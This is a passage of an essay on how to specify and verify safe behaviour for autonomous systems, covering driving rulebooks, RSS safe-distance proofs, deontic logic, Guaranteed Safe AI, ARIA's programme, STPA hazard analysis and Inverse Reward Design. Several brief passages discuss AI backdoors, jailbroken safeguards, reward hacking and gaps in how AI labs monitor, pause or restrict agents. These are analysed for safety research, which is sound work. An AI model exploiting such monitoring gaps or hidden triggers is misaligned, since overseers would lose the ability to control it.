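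Large enough weights can sometimes imitate a strict order. If three rules can only be met or broken, weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce their ranking exactly, because the penalty for breaking the top rule is larger than the penalty for breaking the other two together. This fails when violations vary in degree. If a delay can grow without limit, or a collision can be arbitrarily gentle, some delay will outweigh some collision whatever the weights.

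The strict order has an obvious flaw in this example, because the car may wait all day if the obstacle is a parked van. Censi and colleagues avoid this by ranking the rule against getting blocked above the rule on lane keeping. But then a car behind a stopped school bus also has a reason to pull out, unless a rule about school buses ranks higher still. A rulebook can therefore contain Waymo's mistake, but it has the advantage that someone reading the ranking might notice the mistake.

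The more serious problem is that a tiny gain on the top rule overrides everything below it. Suppose the top rule is to minimise the expected speed of impact with a person, averaged over everything that might happen on a trip. If one route scores 0.0010 metres per second and another scores 0.0009, the second ranks higher even if it takes an hour longer and makes the passengers sick. Staying in the garage ranks above both routes because its expected impact speed is zero.

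Engineers can avoid this by ignoring small violations. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues measured clearance violations as max(0, C − d), where d is the gap between the car and the obstacle and C is a chosen threshold. Once the gap reaches C, extra room no longer reduces the violation, and the choice depends on the lower-ranked rules. This is sensible, but whoever sets C is weighing extra clearance against the detours and delay it would cause, so the measure now includes the trade-off that the ranking was supposed to exclude. I don't think this defeats the case for ranking, since a published threshold is easier to dispute than one weight among hundreds.

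### How planners use the ranking

To act on a ranking of outcomes, a self-driving car must search for the best path that it can physically follow. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, do this with detailed equations for the car's motion. They require every two rules to be either ranked or equal, so no rules are incomparable, and they score each violation from 0 to 1. In their example, avoiding collisions ranks first, lane keeping and the speed limit share second place, and comfort comes last. A path whose worst second-place violation is 0.35 beats one that scores 0.40, and both beat a path that ends in a collision.

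Their planner turns each rule into a condition on steering and acceleration. If the car meets that condition at every moment, it obeys the rule. The planner first looks for a path that satisfies all the rules. If there is none, it tries giving up comfort alone, then lane keeping and the speed limit together, then all three. It considers relaxing the rule against collisions only if those options fail. With three priority levels, there are eight combinations to try. With the dozen groups that Censi and colleagues envisage, there could be 4,096, though the planner stops at the first combination that works.

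The planner also uses weights once it has chosen which rules to relax. It minimises the sum of control effort, tracking error and the weighted amounts of relaxation, so the weights influence how badly the car breaks the rules that the strict order allows it to break.

Xiao and colleagues also use the ranking to grade paths that a car has already driven. A path fails if the planner can find one that is even slightly better. They acknowledge that this test could fail too many paths, and suggest adding a "provisional pass" for borderline cases.

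Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019) raise a different problem in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*: a rulebook contains no explicit assumptions about how other road users behave, so it cannot support a guarantee about what will happen on the road. Their *assume-guarantee profile* is a pair (A, G), where A describes the behaviour a car assumes of others and G the behaviour it guarantees as long as A holds. A is a domain assumption in Jackson's sense, written down next to the specification that depends on it.

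In their example for road traffic, a car assumes that others will not make a collision inevitable and will usually, though not always, obey the law. In return, it guarantees three things:

- It will take no action that makes a collision inevitable.
- It will obey traffic law unless that would lead to an inevitable collision.
- It may break the law to get out of a deadlock, if it can do so safely.

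Phan-Minh and colleagues also object that incomparable rules leave a car's behaviour undefined. They place properties such as safety and comfort in numbered ranks and count how many each action satisfies in each rank. For example, safety might rank first, freedom from deadlock second, and fuel efficiency, comfort and courtesy third. An action that satisfies safety, freedom from deadlock and fuel efficiency then scores [1, 1, 1], while one that satisfies safety, comfort and courtesy scores [1, 0, 2]. The first action wins because it scores higher in the second rank, which the other action's higher score in the third cannot make up for. This method always gives an answer, but it records only whether each property is satisfied, so driving slightly over the speed limit counts the same as driving at twice the limit.

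A profile also makes blame easier to assign, since a car is blameworthy if it breaks its guarantee and thereby makes another car's assumption false. But this does not explain every collision well. In one example from the paper, two cars approach a yellow light. One wrongly believes the light is about to turn red and slows down, while the other correctly believes there is time and drives on. They collide, although each chose the best action given its beliefs. The paper attributes the collision to perception, which its framework leaves to an all-knowing "oracle".

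*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) proves a stronger result by controlling every car. The cars move on a grid, with ten specifications ranked in tiers and a shared protocol for deciding which car goes first. The paper proves that cars never collide, whatever the traffic, and that every car makes progress when traffic is sparse. The proof requires every car to follow the protocol, so it has little bearing on streets shared with human drivers.

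### A safe distance, and who is to blame

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, limits what a car must guarantee when it shares the road with human drivers. No car can rule out every accident, because others can hit it from all sides on a busy motorway. RSS is instead meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It formalises five rules: do not hit a car from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

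The first rule becomes a minimum distance between a rear car travelling at speed v_r and a front car travelling at speed v_f:

d = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)}

Here, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, on the assumption that the front car never brakes harder than b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

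Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe distance is about 40.4 metres.

A short proof shows that this works. The gap must become unsafe before a rear-end collision can happen. At that moment the rear car starts its prescribed response, and the formula ensures that it can stop in time even in the worst case allowed. Either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof for motion along the lane, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous movement.

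RSS also avoids some conflicts without ranking rules. It sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration for each nearby car, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this could easily fail if a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate and brake at once. Where possible, it is better to design rules that never conflict than to rank conflicting ones.

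The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the domain. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe distance rises to about 45.4 metres, and a car that left only 40.4 metres could hit it. Assuming that the front car can stop instantly removes this risk but raises the safe distance to 65.4 metres, which is too long for traffic to flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because these determine what drivers may assume about each other.

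Critics object that RSS tries to ensure that a car does not cause accidents, when it should try to avoid accidents altogether, as Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) report in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) similarly describes RSS as guaranteeing that a car that follows the policy will not be held responsible. Blame can also be a poor guide to whether an action was good. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) notes that RSS can assign responsibility badly when a car departs from the prescribed response and other road users benefit.

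The fifth rule answers part of this criticism, because it requires a car to avoid accidents that somebody else would have caused. It does not help when every option ends in a collision. Censi and colleagues tested their planner on such a case, in which a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path allowed more braking and a slower impact. When the rules gave priority to avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, although the impact was faster.

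The second choice is defensible because swerving would shift the danger to people in the opposite lane who had done nothing wrong. But with fault ranked strictly above harm, the car would stay in its lane even if that killed someone and swerving would only dent a door. Few people would accept that, so a rulebook that separates collisions by fault probably needs a rule about serious injury above both.

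### Exceptions and duties after a breach

Rulebooks treat a rule that gives way as violated. This is odd for an ambulance on call, which does nothing wrong by passing a red light. *Defeasible logic*, which the philosopher Donald Nute developed in the 1980s, handles such exceptions differently. Its ordinary rules hold by default, and a separate ranking says which rule wins when two applicable rules disagree:

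- Rule 1: if the light is red, a vehicle normally stops.
- Rule 2: if the vehicle is an ambulance on call, it normally does not stop for a red light.
- Rule 2 outranks rule 1.

For an ordinary car, only rule 1 applies, so the car must stop. For the ambulance, both rules apply and rule 2 takes priority. Rule 1 therefore doesn't need a written exception to avoid a contradiction, as it would in classical logic.

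Suppose a third rule says that vehicles normally stop for a stopped school bus, and the ambulance comes upon one. If nobody has ranked rule 3 against rule 2, the logic yields no conclusion about whether the ambulance should stop. This is safer than a contradiction because a program can detect the missing answer and request help or fall back on a cautious default.

*Deontic logic* is the logic of obligation and permission. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) applies it to RSS, which the paper interprets as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively. The original model expresses its rules as equations of motion, and the paper argues that a logical version would let engineers derive what the rules imply. Permission is useful here because a rulebook can express it only indirectly, by assigning an action no violation.

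Duties that arise after a breach cause more trouble. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963, and a version for cars might go like this:

- The car ought not to hit anyone.
- It ought to be that, if the car hits no one, it keeps driving.
- If the car hits someone, it ought not to keep driving.
- The car has hit someone.

All four statements can be true together, but in standard deontic logic the first two imply that the car ought to keep driving, and the last two imply that it ought not to. The conflict arises because the first two statements describe an ideal world, which no longer exists once the car has hit someone.

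The usual remedy is to make obligations conditional. "Given a collision, the car ought to stay still" then means that the car stays still in the best outcomes that include a collision. This requires a ranking of bad outcomes as well as good ones, which a rulebook already supplies. If the top rule measures harm to people, its score after a collision still depends on what the car does next, so staying still ranks above dragging someone along the road. Cruise's car would have needed both such a rule and the ability to detect that someone was underneath it.

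### Keeping the reasons for the rules

A ranking shows which rule comes first but not why. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) criticises direct translations of traffic law into logic because they leave the translators' assumptions implicit. The paper also argues that any ranking in a rulebook depends on assumptions about the situation and may not suit every situation, so engineers have to document why they chose it and when it applies.

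The proposed method has three main steps. Engineers first analyse sources such as the German traffic code and legal commentary on it. They then use an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of things and their relations, to record the relevant facts and the rules that connect those facts to permitted manoeuvres. Finally, an automated reasoner checks the ontology for inconsistencies. In one of the two worked examples, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing, and the engineers must make an assumption about whether the pedestrian intends to cross. The method records that assumption so that someone can later examine what happens if it is false.

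This is a good answer to the objection that ranked rules omit the reasons behind them. It could also have helped at Warsaw. If the speed limit in the A320's braking logic had been recorded as an assumption, someone writing Lufthansa's manual could have seen how little margin the airline's windshear procedure left.

Salem and colleagues report that documenting assumptions helped them find and deal with gaps in their own specifications. But two examples from one legal system cannot show whether the method would work for 200 rules, and they acknowledge that ontologies are hard to scale. Writing down a reason also does not make it correct. Boeing stated its assumption that pilots would respond quickly to MCAS but tested it badly.

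### Each measure is a proxy

Even a well-documented ranking depends on how each rule measures a violation. Censi and colleagues give two ways to measure violations of a 45 km/h speed limit: the time the car spends above the limit, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess over the limit.

Suppose a higher-ranked rule requires a car to clear a narrow 200-metre bridge within 15 seconds, before an oncoming lorry arrives. At 45 kilometres per hour the crossing takes 16 seconds, so the car has to speed. Ignoring the time it needs to accelerate, it can cross at 50 in 14.4 seconds or at 90 in 8 seconds. The first measure gives scores of 14.4 and 8, so the car crosses at 90. The second gives 72 and 360, so it crosses at 50. Both measures express the same speed limit and give zero to a car that obeys it. They differ only when the car has to break the limit, which is the situation rulebooks are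 supposed to handle.

The same problem affects the most important rule. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring harm by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. This is much better than counting collisions, because braking reduces the measured harm even when the car cannot avoid hitting someone. But the same energy does more damage to a head than to a leg, and a gentle push can be fatal if it sends a cyclist under a lorry. A planner that minimises this proxy for injury will therefore sometimes choose the more harmful collision.

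Strict priority makes such errors more consequential. If the top-ranked measure of harm wrongly rates the more dangerous of two paths as slightly safer, the car takes that path, whatever the lower rules favour. In a weighted sum, the other terms can outweigh a small mistake of this kind.

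## The case for proving safety against a model of the world

A car can only choose actions, so applying a rulebook that ranks outcomes requires predicting which outcome each action will lead to. Supporters of the second view want to express these predictions mathematically and prove that the system stays safe as long as they hold.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this family of approaches its name. Their paper has 17 authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and it sets out a research agenda, not a finished method. The agenda has three components:

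- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines mathematically which of those effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* establishes how far the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

In Jackson's terms, the world model is a formal version of the domain assumptions E. The safety specification, despite its name, is closer to the requirement R than to S, because it concerns effects in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues want the theorem to include formal versions of E and R, which ordinary verification leaves out. For MCAS, such a proof would have needed a model of the angle-of-attack sensors. If the model had allowed a sensor to fail, the proof would have failed unless the model also assumed that pilots would respond in time.

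The formal definition uses a policy π and a world model m. Given the current state and an action, m returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates this value, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. Ideally, Dalrymple and colleagues would have the public set that range through deliberation.

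The model returns a set of distributions because modellers often cannot assign a probability to an event. They may know that a pedestrian could step into the road but not how likely this is. The model can include both possibilities, and the verifier has to show that the car is safe in either case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, since an accurate model of people would itself amount to a very advanced AI.

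They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, to reduce the pressure to optimise further. The CoastRunners boat could never fully satisfy its objective, because it could always score more by hitting another target.

### A braking controller

Suppose a car approaches a wall at speed v, and d is its distance from a line one metre in front of the wall. In the world model, the controller picks an acceleration every half-second, the car can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and full braking slows it at 5 metres per second squared until it stops. The safety specification is that d never falls below zero.

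The car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so its spare distance is

s = d − v²/10

The controller brakes fully unless s is at least 0.7v + 0.35. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop plus a margin of 14.35 metres, so it has to brake if it is less than 54.35 metres from the line. With the same values, RSS gives the same safe distance behind a stationary car. When the car has enough room, any system may choose the acceleration, even a neural network that nobody understands.

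The proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that no step can make false. Here the invariant is s ≥ 0. Each metre driven at acceleration a uses up 1 + a/5 metres of spare distance: one metre of road, plus a/5 metres of extra stopping distance. That leaves two cases:

- If the car brakes fully, a is −5 and the car uses no spare distance, because its stopping distance shrinks as fast as the road runs out.
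- Otherwise, a is at most 2, so each metre uses at most 1.4 metres of spare distance. The car covers at most 0.5v + 0.25 metres in half a second, which uses at most 0.7v + 0.35. The controller has already checked that the car has this much.

So s never falls below zero if it starts at zero or above. Since a stopping distance cannot be negative, d never falls below zero either, as the specification requires. The guarantee covers a car that starts 100 metres away at 20 metres per second, because it has 60 metres to spare. It does not cover a car that starts 30 metres away at that speed, because that car cannot stop in time.

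If the road might be wet, the model can allow for full braking as weak as 4 metres per second squared. The same proof works with 4 in place of 5, but at 20 metres per second the car must now start braking about 65.4 metres from the line. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this kind of caution wherever it is feasible, and in this example it means braking 11 metres earlier.

### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on its own scale, by how much safety it would provide if built successfully. The scales have different lengths, and a level on one does not correspond to the same level on another.

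| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitive judgements by a pool of people | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, checked against human-made ones | Ordinary language interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
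| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical formulas with neural networks defining some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal parts written by AI and all audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
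| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known measure of what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The braking proof reaches level 10, but its specification is only at level 3, because avoiding one wall is a very limited property. A single system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

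Specifications become harder to write as a system's tasks become more open-ended. To forbid a chatbot from giving harmful advice, for example, engineers would have to define harm and model what people do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, that an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a better one. Somebody still has to choose the default and rate the outcomes. For self-driving cars, they suggest a rulebook for the behaviour of the whole vehicle, which avoids some of this work because nobody has to define formally what counts as recognising a pedestrian.

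### When the guarantee is a probability

Often the most a verifier can offer is an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computation. The world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this case. If a policy provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the specification holds in the real world with probability at least

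(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the braking model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any half-second. The bound is then 99.3 per cent for an hour of driving but only 37 per cent for 139 hours. The car may do much better than this, since a wrong model does not always lead to a collision. Guaranteeing 99.9 per cent over the 139 hours would require an ε of about one in a billion. Showing that by observation alone would take roughly 400,000 hours of driving without an error in the model, so engineers would need other grounds for trusting the model, such as well-established physics.

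### Proofs compared with tests

A proof covers every case in the model, while tests and simulations cover only the cases that are run. The braking proof holds for every combination of speed and distance that satisfies the starting condition, and for any number of half-seconds.

Dalrymple and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example of what testing can miss. OpenAI evaluated it for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They add that someone could hide a trigger for bad behaviour in a model so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking a code. Even good test results are reliable only if conditions stay the same. A car that drives a million miles without a failure may do worse later if other drivers learn that they can bully it.

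One advantage of real-world tests is that they can reveal a false assumption, for example when the car brakes on a road more slippery than the braking model assumes.

The other main argument for proof is that people can check a proof without trusting whoever found it. Finding the invariant in the braking example takes some ingenuity, but checking it takes a few lines of algebra. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a checker for the proof language Metamath that is only 300 lines long. An untrustworthy AI could therefore search for the proof while people rely only on the small checker. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that such a checker is much harder to reward hack than a set of software tests, because the AI has to prove its code correct in all cases.

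### Is proof the only way?

Tegmark and Omohundro go further, arguing that proof is probably the only way to control AI systems more capable than people. They want computer hardware that can run powerful AI only if the software carries a proof that it meets agreed safety standards. AI systems could write the software and the proof, but not the checker. They expect most of these programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Engineers would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as code. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both men, leave open what kind of system the verifier examines.

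Tegmark and Omohundro start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that, since computers have a finite number of states, there must be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof. A sufficiently capable AI might find that way, and would use it if it were malicious.

This is sound for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, because if the machine can never violate the property, a list of all its states would prove it. But a machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody may ever find a proof that exists, so failing to find one does not show that the machine is unsafe.

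Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe even if no one has written out a proof. They object that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a hostile AI could manipulate. This is a good reason to want proofs when facing a capable adversary, but it shows only that other methods of control cannot offer the same certainty, not that they would all fail.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

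The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would deploy a system only after verifying it against a world model. The gatekeeper would be demonstrated in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

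The programme started in mid-2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, mostly on mathematical languages for writing world models, specifications and certificates. In April 2025, nine more teams received funding to work towards applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

The plan then changed considerably. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In *Safeguarded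 AI*, the revised version of May 2026, Ammann writes that the plan also changed because international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely.

By late 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on problems such as containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. In its call for further proposals, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions about attackers, and a separate team will then try to break the results. Ammann cites a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier US military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter that carried people.

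The results in physical domains are more modest. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built models of their processes and is now working with companies on applications. ARIA has not announced a gatekeeper controlling a safety-critical physical system.

ARIA attributes its changes mainly to the speed of AI progress, so they aren't evidence that the method failed. But most of the programme's findings will now be about software security, where specifications are often easier to write. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example that nobody should gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A comparable specification for a car in traffic would need a model of pedestrians, weather and other drivers. ARIA has cut back the part of the programme most likely to show whether anyone can build such a model.

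### What the approach depends on

Even a perfect proof checker would not be enough. Guaranteed Safe AI also depends on these premises:

- AI makes it affordable to find proofs for large, realistic systems. Proof effort has historically grown badly with the size of the system, as Ammann acknowledges.
- The system that runs is the one that the verifier examined. If the world departs from the model, a monitor notices in time for a backup controller to take over.
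- The world model includes every effect that matters for safety, or errs on the side of caution. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to doubters that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. They add that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.
- The specification captures the goal well enough to survive optimisation. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm may work in normal situations and fail once a capable system optimises for it.

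Ammann expects the last two to matter more as AI takes over the search for proofs, because people will then have to place most of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions behind them. Part of ARIA's programme therefore funds tools that help people write and question specifications, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

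## The case for treating every written goal as provisional

Guaranteed Safe AI needs a specification that captures the goal. Two schools of thought hold that no specification should be treated as final. Systems-safety engineers who follow Nancy Leveson of MIT expect written requirements to contain mistakes and analyse the whole system to find them. A group of AI researchers that began at Berkeley designs machines to treat their written objective as uncertain evidence of what their designers wanted.

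### Accidents in which no part fails

Older methods of hazard analysis break a system into parts, examine how each part might fail and combine the results. Leveson objects that software has made another kind of accident common, in which every part meets its requirements but the parts together do something dangerous. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensitive detectors in the spacecraft's legs registered a touchdown. Unfolding the legs also set off the detectors. This was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the engines shut off 40 metres above the surface.

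Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe if something in it enforces the right constraints, such as keeping the engines on until the spacecraft has landed. Software, a pilot, a maintenance procedure or a regulator can enforce a constraint. Accidents happen when a necessary constraint is missing or isn't enforced well enough. The main job is therefore to discover which constraints the whole system needs, and a requirements document records only what engineers have discovered so far.

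### A hazard analysis of aircraft brakes

Leveson's method for finding these constraints is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. The handbook applies it to an automatic brake that slows an airliner after landing.

The analysts start with *losses*, the outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Here the losses include deaths, injuries and damage to the aircraft.

The next step is to identify *hazards*. A hazard is a system state that engineers can influence and that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, which can happen if it does not slow down enough after landing. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that the aircraft must decelerate at a certain rate within a certain time of landing. The handbook leaves both numbers blank because STPA identifies the need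 for a limit but not its value.

The analysts then draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what and which information comes back. The pilots arm the brake controller and can override it. The controller commands the brakes and receives the wheel speeds and a signal showing whether weight is on the wheels. It uses this feedback to maintain a *process model*, an internal record of the aircraft's state, such as "in the air" or "landed".

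With the diagram in hand, they look for *unsafe control actions*. A controller can omit a necessary command, give a command in the wrong situation, give it at the wrong time, or keep it up for too short or too long a time. For the brakes, this produces dangers such as these:

- The controller does not brake after landing.
- It brakes during a normal take-off.
- It brakes after landing, but too late.
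- It stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Finally, the analysts write *loss scenarios*, which explain how each of these could happen. For example, the wheel speed might briefly read zero after landing while the anti-skid system is working, so the controller's process model shows that the aircraft has already stopped and the controller doesn't brake. Or the process model might show that the aircraft is still flying. The handbook's possible reasons include wheels that slide on a wet runway and conflicting signals in a crosswind landing. Other scenarios begin with a correct command that the brakes don't carry out, perhaps because of a wiring error.

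Water and a crosswind were present at Warsaw. In Jackson's terms, many of these scenarios are ways for the domain assumptions E to be false, and a similar list for MCAS would have to include a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. This is not evidence that STPA would have predicted either accident, since Leveson and Thomas wrote 25 years after Warsaw and describe a very similar accident in their introduction. Leveson reports better evidence from some comparisons in which analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. But she gives no figures and is assessing her own method.

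Analysts using STPA treat their results as provisional too. If they find a dangerous command that leads to none of the listed hazards, the list may be incomplete, and they revise it. They also link every constraint to the hazard it is meant to prevent, and every hazard to the losses it could cause, so an engineer who wants to change a constraint years later can see what it was for.

The weak point of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is that nobody can prove the analysts have thought of every situation in which a command is dangerous, even though Leveson and Thomas describe its four kinds of unsafe control action as provably complete. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, was still looking for a way to check whether a set of scenarios is complete and to find the gaps.

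STPA is still compatible with formal rules, as long as engineers keep asking whether the rules are the right ones. Abdulkhaleq, for example, developed an algorithm that translates unsafe scenarios from STPA into constraints in linear temporal logic, so that engineers can formally verify software against them.

### The same analysis for an AI developer

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic company whose internal code an AI agent can write and change. The losses they considered included the loss of human control over that code and the company's infrastructure, and the hazards included safeguards that no longer match what the model can do.

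The most concrete results come from a related method called STECA, which examines a written description of how people intend to run a system. Carlucci and colleagues compiled such a description from regulations and published safety frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found about 50 places where it was incomplete or inconsistent. For four actions, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting a model, the documents named nobody to carry them out. They named somebody who could expand a model's deployment but nobody who could reduce it.

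The documents covered monitoring in much more detail, but Carlucci and colleagues still questioned whether a 30-minute delay was short enough, given how quickly an agent can act. In their STPA analysis, they also raised the concern that a sound intervention can come too late to work.

Tests of the model alone would miss these problems, which involve the people and procedures around it. But the findings cover published documents, and a company may have filled the gaps privately. Carlucci and colleagues also expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams from the same sources and find different hazards.

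### An objective as evidence

Hazard analysis depends on people to notice a missing constraint, whereas *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) aims to make a robot cautious even when nobody has noticed it. The paper assumes that designers tend to choose a proxy that produces good behaviour, by their own true standards, in the situations they have in mind. A robot that knows those situations can work backwards from the proxy to the objectives that would explain the designer's choice.

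Each possible true objective is a list of weights w, one for each feature of a path, such as the amount of grass it crosses. A path's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. If w̃ is the proxy and M̃ is the environment the designer had in mind, the *posterior*, meaning the probability of w once the robot has taken the proxy into account, is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

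The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(w) is the prior probability of w. φ̃ is the average features of the robot's path when it optimises the proxy in M̃, so w·φ̃ is that path's score if w is the true objective. β is larger when the designer is better at choosing proxies. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy the designer could have written. Without it, an objective that gave every path a high score would look probable whatever the designer wrote.

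### Terrain that the designer never considered

In the paper's running example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She thinks only of dirt and grass, but the robot later comes across lava. The numbers below are invented to show how the method handles this.

Alice's proxy deducts 1 point for each square of dirt and 3 for each square of grass. It omits lava, so it deducts nothing for lava squares. In training, the robot can reach the target across four squares of dirt or two of grass. The proxy scores these paths −4 and −6, so the robot takes the dirt.

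Suppose the robot considers three possible objectives that are equally probable at first. A and B match the proxy on dirt and grass, but lava is very bad under A and very good under B. Under C, grass is no worse than dirt and lava makes no difference. Suppose also that β is 1 and that the only other proxy Alice could have written would have sent the robot across the grass. For A and B, exp(β w·φ̃)/Z(w) is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.88. For C it is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻²), or 0.12, because the shorter path across the grass scores higher under C. Scaling the three numbers to add up to 1 gives the probabilities in the table.

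After training, the robot can take a shortcut across one square of dirt and one of lava, or a detour across six squares of dirt.

| Possible objective | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Probability | Short cut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | −10 | 47% | −11 | −6 |
| B | −1 | −3 | +10 | 47% | +9 | −6 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | 6% | −1 | −6 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally scores the short cut −1 and the detour −6, so it drives into the lava. The inference alone does not prevent this, because lava scores zero on average over the three objectives and the short cut still scores −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot choose the path with the best worst-case score. The short cut could score as low as −11, while the detour always scores −6, so the robot takes the detour.

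Alice's choice of proxy is evidence about grass, which is why C has become improbable. No training path contained lava, so her choice tells us nothing about it, and A and B stay equally probable however good a designer she is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulation, on grid maps that contained lava only after training. Their robot avoided lava much better than one that optimised the proxy literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. All the robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target. In a test that imitated reward hacking, two sensors agreed during training, but lava later gave a target reading on one and a grass reading on the other. Their robot went to a target that both sensors identified. No human designers took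 part, so the experiments did not test the central assumption about how people choose proxies.

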